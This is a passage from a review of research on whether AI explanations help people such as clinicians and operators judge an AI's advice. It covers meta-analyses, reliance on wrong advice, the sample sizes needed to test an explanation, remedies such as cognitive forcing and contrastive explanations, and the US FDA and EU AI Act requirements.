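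Interviews can reveal which parts of an explanation professionals find useful for checking an AI's output. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), users discussed several explanations of an AI that judged how far a cancer had spread. One type let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI got from the lesions to the cancer's stage. Another, which followed clinical reasoning, earned the most trust but took more mental effort to use. An abstract diagram often reduced trust. An explanation can therefore help users catch some kinds of error but not others, and a single accuracy figure would not show which.

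None of these observations shows whether the professionals' decisions got better or worse. Measuring that would require a correct answer for each case and a comparison group without the explanation. In sepsis there is often no agreed best treatment, and a patient can die after good care or recover after poor care. An observer who sees a clinician dismiss a recommendation therefore can't tell whether the clinician was right to do so.

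## What reviews and meta-analyses find

A pooled effect is a weighted average of the results of many experiments, with more precise results usually counting for more. Researchers first put the results on a common scale, typically by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

### Explanations compared with advice alone

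Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, gathered 33 studies from 27 articles. In a comparison of 7,706 people, those who saw advice with an explanation were more accurate than those who saw advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, as they did among people who saw the AI's answers in Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task, this is less than one extra correct decision per hundred. People who had advice and an explanation beat people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably comes from the advice.

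Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag used a standard checklist to rate each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after assignment to groups.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation to advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The estimate for the low-risk studies was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and was no longer significant.

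The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimate was 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs influenced the advice, 0.07 for those that show similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the aid to give different advice. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit. The suggestion would be consistent with the results from mazes and circuit boards, where the display let people check the advice quickly.

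In an earlier synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice. They found nearly the same average effect, 0.07, but with much less certainty (−0.15 to 0.30). Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar experiment would probably lie, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. For a designer considering one particular display, this range is more useful than the average because it includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

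The results at either extreme are shaky. The worst, −0.55, comes from the reoffending task, where people who saw the rule scored 60.0% and people who saw only the AI's answer scored 63.9%. Schemmer and colleagues calculated an interval for this effect that excludes zero, although Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant difference among their three groups. The best, 1.36, comes from an experiment on insulin doses by van der Waa and colleagues (2021). It is based on 15 people who saw examples and a comparison group counted as only eight, because the meta-analysis split that group between two comparisons. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the original experiment found no significant effect on performance.

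The two meta-analyses also treat confidence figures differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation, so they had to exclude the experiments by Bansal and colleagues from this comparison, because everyone who received the AI's help in those experiments saw one. Haag counted advice with a confidence figure as unexplained. Neither choice is wrong, but a harmful confidence display would lower the pooled effect of explanations under Schemmer and colleagues' definition and raise it under Haag's.

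### Comparing different experiments

Many more studies compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

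Explanations did not significantly change either result. The gain over people working alone was 0.62 when the AI explained its output and 0.65 when it did not. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might focus less on explanations and instead study how to divide work between people and AI.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Many of the results with and without explanations came from different experiments, which could also have differed in their tasks, participants or AIs. When the person was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If researchers tended to add explanations in tasks where people were weak, the comparison could have hidden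 a real benefit. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses these studies and considers another difference between them, whether participants had feedback they could learn from.

The same researchers have since found more favourable results for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run contains 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

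This apparent reversal of the 2024 result doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gain. The analysis again compares different experiments and measures gains against people working alone, so the same pattern would appear if the AIs that explained their answers also gave better ones. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that features overlap across studies. Haag's estimate is smaller but more relevant to whether an explanation adds anything to advice.

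### Why reviews of transparency disagree

Findings on automation transparency are less consistent. A 2023 meta-analysis of 81 studies by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found benefits, and other researchers cite it as evidence that people can use more transparent automation more accurately without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 experiments and also reports an overall trend towards benefit. Results were promising when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, but they varied with the task, the agent and how well the display integrated the extra information.

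Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found little evidence for transparency as a general design principle. The analysis pooled ten experiments, and in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi states that "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance" in comparable studies. Transparency may still improve performance, since ten experiments with varied results can easily fail to establish a real benefit.

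The reviewers disagree partly because they included different studies. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised experiments that involved uncertainty and vulnerability and made one of several predefined comparisons between displays. Forty-six experiments qualified, and 30 of those measured task performance. Rajabiyazdi could not analyse some experiments because their results were reported incompletely or in an unusable form. The review of 17 experiments could include such results because it described trends instead of calculating an average. But counting trends can give a small, uncertain improvement as much weight as a large, well-measured one.

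Experiments on "transparency" also differ in what they compare. Rajabiyazdi distinguishes displays that add one type of information from those that add two or more. With either kind of display, the comparison group may already see several types of information, so an experiment may have no group that sees only the advice. A designer could not use an average that includes such experiments to decide whether to explain at all.

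The same display can look good or bad depending on which outcome a reviewer considers. Of the 46 eligible experiments, 38 measured trust, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness. A reviewer who counts better situation awareness as a benefit may judge a display more favourably than one who looks only at task performance. Rajabiyazdi cites a study by Adhikari and colleagues (2019) in which people performed worse with more information but reported that they understood the system's reasoning better.

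How often the automation was right probably matters too. Gegoff and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid but not from a highly reliable one. Two reviewers could therefore reach different averages only because one included more experiments with unreliable aids. Rajabiyazdi grouped the ten experiments by the number of tasks participants had to manage and by the skill they needed, not by reliability. Even those groupings could show little, because only two experiments had a single task and eight required the same level of skill.

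The reviews suggest that transparency often helps, but they do not justify assuming it will help on a new display. The ten-study result also needs caution because Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the experiments or the risk that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

### Gains and losses behind an average

If an explanation makes people follow right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often, its effect on accuracy in a task with two possible answers depends on how often the aid is right.

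| Aid is right | Gained on right advice | Lost on wrong advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 4.50 points | 1.50 points | +3.00 points |
| 75% of the time | 3.75 points | 3.75 points | 0 |
| 60% of the time | 3.00 points | 6.00 points | −3.00 points |

If three experiments of equal size each tested one of these aids, the average change would be zero. A reader might conclude that the explanation does nothing, although it made people considerably more likely to follow wrong advice in every experiment. A reader who saw only the middle experiment could make the same mistake.

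Several studies that Schemmer and colleagues summarise have something like this pattern. In the insulin experiment, people given explanations agreed with the aid more often whether or not it was right, but their performance did not change significantly. Carton and colleagues (2020) highlighted passages in online comments that a classifier had labelled as toxic. The highlights made no significant difference to accuracy, but people tended to flag fewer harmless comments and miss more toxic ones. For a moderator who mainly wants to catch abuse, that would be a worse result despite the similar accuracy.

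Buçinca and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs with help from an AI. Example-based explanations helped participants recognise the AI's mistakes better than rule-based ones did, but participants preferred and trusted the rule-based ones more. Averaging the results for both kinds of explanation would hide the difference in how much they helped.

Müller's 2024 review of 68 user studies found that saliency maps could improve people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. When people had to judge the image, as radiologists and factory inspectors do, the maps usually helped only if the AI was right. In tasks where people had to judge the AI itself, for example by predicting what it would do, the maps usually helped when it was wrong. An explanation that helps a developer find a model's faults may therefore not help an operator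 reject its wrong advice.

Meta-analysts rarely have the figures needed to pool results for correct and wrong advice separately. Schemmer and colleagues used overall accuracy, as did Haag, because many experiments measured it. An experiment can report overall accuracy reliably even if it contains very few wrong-advice trials. The study of boxes and comparison images on X-rays gave each physician only two such trials, so a separate estimate for wrong advice would be imprecise. The arrow study by Gaube and colleagues had none, so no such estimate is possible.

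Researchers also measure reliance in different ways, which adds to the problem. Many of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis recorded participants' unaided answers first, so their overreliance figures can exclude people who would have made the same mistake without help. Many of the simulator and online experiments did not record unaided answers, so their figures include those people. An average of the two kinds of figure would have no clear meaning.

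Many studies also lack a suitable control group. Haag found 235 reports that tested a relevant kind of explanation on people and measured their performance, but excluded 82 of them for this reason.

### How often explanations cause net harm

None of these syntheses directly reports how many explanations lowered accuracy. In the forest plot by Schemmer and colleagues, which shows each result with its margin of error, five of the 11 effects are below zero, but three of those five are within 0.1 of zero. Only the reoffending result has an interval entirely below zero.

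The meta-analysis used a statistical model in which the true effects of explanations vary between experiments along a normal curve, with an average of 0.07 and a standard deviation of about 0.27. On that curve, about 40% of explanations would reduce accuracy, including 16% that would reduce it by at least 0.2. About 32% would increase it by at least 0.2. These percentages are very uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only 11 comparisons, two of which tested confidence figures.

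Haag includes 68 comparisons but does not report a prediction interval. If all the comparisons were about equally precise, the published figures would imply that roughly a third of the true effects were negative. Most of the variation came from five unusual results, and without them the share would be closer to one in eight. Those results should still count when estimating how often harm occurs. Removing them barely changed the average, so they were probably a mixture of gains and losses.

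These estimates include explanations of every quality, and many of the negative effects would be too small for a designer to notice. The estimates also apply to short classification tasks, not to the work of a pilot or plant operator who has several other jobs to do. Haag could not test whether the correctness of an explanation or the accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered, because most studies did not report suitable measures or were too similar to one another. The pooled evidence therefore gives no separate estimate for poorly designed explanations, which could do serious harm and still barely change the average if they were a small minority of those tested.

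## Testing an explanation, and remedies that have been tried

A designer can't predict what a new display will do from published averages, because the effects of explanations vary so much. The designer has to test the display by randomly assigning operators to three groups. One group works unaided, one sees the aid's advice alone, and one sees the advice with the explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation. The unaided group shows how often operators would have been right or wrong anyway, and whether the aid is worth having.

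### Setting up the comparison

The participants should be people who will use the aid, doing their own kind of work. Such tests are rare in research. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Participants should also do their usual other tasks during the test, and the designer should score those too. The clock should keep running while participants read the explanation, which it did not do in the convoy experiments.

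The question participants answer can change how much attention they pay to the aid. Warren and colleagues piloted their fact-checking experiment with five people, asking whether each claim was true or false. In the early sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. These changes made sense for a study of explanations, but they could exaggerate the influence of an aid that operators are free to ignore.

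Trials in which the aid gives wrong advice should use errors it has made in the past, with the explanations it would have shown, since errors invented by a designer may be easier to spot. The designer also has to know how common errors are in the test, because frequent errors may keep people alert. A second session with fewer errors is a useful check.

The designer should score right and wrong advice separately, since a gain on one can hide a loss on the other, and then weight the two results by how often the aid is right in actual use. Suppose a quarter of the advice in a test is wrong, and an explanation makes people follow right advice 2 percentage points more often and wrong advice 10 points more often. In a task with two possible answers, accuracy falls by 1 point. If the aid is right 95% of the time in actual use, the same changes would raise accuracy by 1.4 points. The explanation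 could still do more harm than good if following wrong advice has much worse consequences than rejecting right advice.

The test should record the time each decision takes. It should ask operators for a first answer before showing them the advice only if they will also give one at work, because answering first can change the result. In the apartment-price experiments, the harm from showing the model's formula was no longer significant when people had to estimate each price first.

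Ratings can help a designer find what confuses or annoys operators, but they can't replace measuring accuracy, as the trust ratings in the first convoy experiment showed.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose operators who see only the advice reject 60% of wrong advice, and the designer wants to detect a fall to 50% when the explanation is added. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power), using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The number of wrong-advice trials needed in each group is then:

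(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 385

With six wrong-advice trials per person, 65 people per group would be enough if all the answers were independent. Answers from the same person rarely are, because a sceptical person tends to reject most advice and a trusting person tends to accept it. If those answers have a correlation of 0.2, the designer must multiply the number of trials by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2, which is 2. Each group then needs 770 trials, or about 129 people.

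Giving each person more trials helps less and less. The table assumes the same correlation of 0.2.

| Wrong-advice trials per person | Cases per person if a quarter of the advice is wrong | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 385 |
| 2 | 8 | 231 |
| 6 | 24 | 129 |
| 12 | 48 | 103 |
| 24 | 96 | 90 |

Even with an unlimited number of trials, each group would need 77 people. The size of the fall matters more than the number of trials. With six wrong-advice trials each, a study with 32 people per group could detect a fall from 60% to 40%, but detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take 511 per group. The convoy experiments had 20 people per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate harmful effect.

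Few hospitals or plants can recruit 129 specialists for each group. Those that can't could have each operator use both displays, on different cases and in random order, so that differences between operators affect the comparison much less. However, habits learned with one display may carry over to the other. Organisations that use the same aid could also run the test together.

If every participant sees the same six errors, the result may depend on those particular errors, no matter how many people take part. It is better to draw each participant's cases from a larger pool.

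An explanation may be harmful even if a test finds no statistically significant difference. The designer should decide beforehand how large a fall in the share of wrong advice that operators reject would be tolerable, then check that the 95% interval excludes a fall that large. If operators reject 60% of wrong advice with or without the explanation, ruling out a fall of 10 points takes about 377 independent trials per group, nearly as many as detecting one.

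### Making operators think first

If a test reveals harm, the remedy depends on the cause. A designer can relabel a number that operators misread, but a persuasive explanation of wrong advice is harder to fix. One approach is cognitive forcing, which adds a step to the interface that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the operator think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

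Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It suggested four replacements and explained each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Two ordinary displays showed this at once, one of them adding a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three others used forcing:

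- *on demand*: people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button
- *update*: people made their own choice first and could then change it
- *wait*: people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
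| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Going by the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and about 67% of the time with forcing. The extra caution seems to have caused roughly as many errors as it prevented. Forcing would still be worthwhile where following wrong advice is a more serious error than rejecting right advice.

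Every group with the AI saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether forcing undoes harm that the explanation caused. Removing the explanation might have worked as well. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, but each person faced only three wrong suggestions per display, too few to rank the kinds of forcing reliably.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. Among participants above the median, cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions followed from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. With the ordinary displays, this second group followed fewer wrong suggestions than the first mainly because they made more mistakes of their own.

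The researchers conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than others, but their evidence is mixed. Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Only the group with a high need for cognition improved significantly at getting the whole replacement right, from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. A significant improvement in only one group does not establish that the two groups differ.

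The people with a high need for cognition were also the ones who disliked forcing. On five-point scales, they rated their trust in the AI at 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without, and their wish to use the system often at 3.44 with forcing and 3.75 without. The others rated the two types of display about equally. Across the experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people did best with the displays they liked and trusted least, so a designer who relied on ratings would probably have rejected forcing.

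Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait is impossible for a convoy commander who has 15 seconds to respond. The researchers propose using forcing only when it is likely to improve the decision, but this requires a system that can predict when the operator is about to accept a mistake.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance, but they cite only one paper for forcing. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Interactive explanations, which were meant to engage people more, also failed to reduce overreliance in an experiment by Liu and colleagues described in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024).

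### Leaving something out

A designer can also force people to think by showing only part of the explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

The maze experiments suggest a possible reason for this result, which is that hiding part of a solution people could otherwise check quickly makes checking harder and removes some of the benefit. Partial explanations might work better when the full version is a persuasive argument that can't help people find an error, but this result doesn't cover that case.

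### Answering a likely mistake

A contrastive explanation gives the operator reasons the aid chose one option rather than another, whereas an ordinary explanation gives reasons for the choice alone. A contrastive explanation can be shorter because it covers only the differences between the options, and it may correct a misconception if the designer picks the right alternative for the comparison.

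Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict that alternative. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, abilities and preferences. The system produced each explanation in four steps:

1. A simulated AI chose an exercise.
2. A second model, fitted to the unaided choices of other laypeople, predicted what a person would probably choose instead.
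3. A program compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's rankings.
4. A language model turned the differences into prose.

For someone who wanted to lose weight, such an explanation could point out that running is better cardiovascular exercise than pilates.

The 628 participants completed five cases without help, 14 with their assigned display, and five more without help. One group had no AI at any stage. The AI was right in ten of the 14 cases. Scores on the last five cases, adjusted for scores on the first five, measured what participants had learned.

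| Display | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with a likely choice learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. This could matter for operators who have to take over when an aid fails. But the contrast did not help people while they were using the AI. They were right 56% of the time, against 58% with ordinary explanations, and followed wrong advice just as often. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 14% of the time across all the displays with AI, compared with 29% for people without it.

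The design may have hidden a benefit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually worse, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer. Operators might reject more wrong advice if the alternative were correct, but a system can't guarantee that it will be.

Committing to an answer first did not protect people when the display then explained why their choice was worse, so two remedies that work separately can fail when combined. The researchers suspect that the explanation was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first. People also felt less competent and less free to choose with this display than with the contrast shown before they had decided.

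The benefit to learning was also uneven. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking reached 52% with the predicted contrast, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

No group in the experiment received advice without an explanation, so it compares one explanation with another. The comparison with the group that had no AI may also overstate the AI's benefit, because Buçinca and colleagues removed very low scorers only from the groups that used the AI. They tested learning at the end of a single session, so the improvement may not last.

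### Giving evidence instead of advice

The computer scientist Tim Miller questions whether an aid should recommend anything. *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of decision support for pilots, summarises his argument that advice starting with a recommendation doesn't match how people make decisions and takes control away from them. Miller proposes what he calls evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each option for the operator to weigh.

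In the convoy task, RoboLeader would list the hazards and safe stretches on both routes without proposing a detour. This avoids two causes of overreliance, because operators have no recommendation to anchor on and can see the evidence for and against each route. The drawback is that operators have more to read, which might be manageable with two routes, but an operator with ten possible diagnoses would need a way to decide which to examine.

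The closest tests don't show whether it works. Bansal et al. and Palod et al. showed people both sides and found no clear benefit, but they kept the AI's answer on the screen. Buçinca et al. mention a closer version, in which people refine their own hypotheses and see which evidence agrees or conflicts with them. People seem to prefer this to criticism of a decision they have already made, but that preference doesn't show that they make better decisions.

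A simpler alternative is to give operators the information without a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own skill, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. People did learn when they saw only the explanations, presumably because they had to use the information to reach an answer.

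In the meal experiment, wrong suggestions reduced the share of people who found the right ingredient from 49% to between 8% and 27%. Withholding the AI's suggestions would have prevented this loss, but it would also have prevented the larger gain on meals where the AI was right. Withholding suggestions makes most sense when operators with the same information are about as accurate as the aid.

### Explaining before and after the work

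Operators often use automation because they are too busy to do everything themselves, so they have little time to read explanations while using it. Some human-factors researchers therefore suggest moving much of the explanation to planning before the task and debriefing after it.

Before a mission, a convoy commander could learn which hazards RoboLeader accounts for, how old its reports may be, and when it will propose a detour. During the mission, a short message would be enough, because the commander would already know the reason for most proposals. Afterwards, the commander could review the wrong proposals with their full explanations and learn to recognise similar ones.

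Cabrera and colleagues came close to testing the first half of this idea when they gave participants descriptions of an AI's behaviour, and they found that these could improve accuracy. The evidence for the second half comes from human teams. In a meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 people, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average, or 0.67 standard deviations. Those debriefings were discussions between people about their own work, so the result may not apply to explanations from an automated system.

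A debriefing comes too late to correct the decision it concerns, and planning can't cover every fault. A commander who knows RoboLeader's general rules still needs to be told during the mission if its information about a particular road is out of date. The display should keep such facts and leave out what the operator could have learned in advance.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the way software explains itself can help determine whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration sets out in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or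 treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software has to meet all four conditions, so a program that analyses chest X-rays remains a device however well it explains its results. For software that might qualify, the law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. That is sensible, since a clinician with no time to read an explanation can't use it to check the recommendation.

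The legal condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so it does not require evidence that clinicians actually review the reasons or make better decisions when they do. Validating an algorithm also does not test how its explanation affects clinicians. The guidance is not binding. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians could review a biased model's heatmaps, and its advice still misled them.

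Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. It also names automation bias as a tendency they must be able to remain aware of.

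Neither article applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists in an annex, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law.

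Neither article requires a provider to show that people decide better with an explanation than with the advice alone. The Act separately requires testing of high-risk systems but does not prescribe that comparison. A provider could still offer the results of a three-group test as evidence that it complies, because Article 13 is meant to enable appropriate use, which is close to appropriate reliance.
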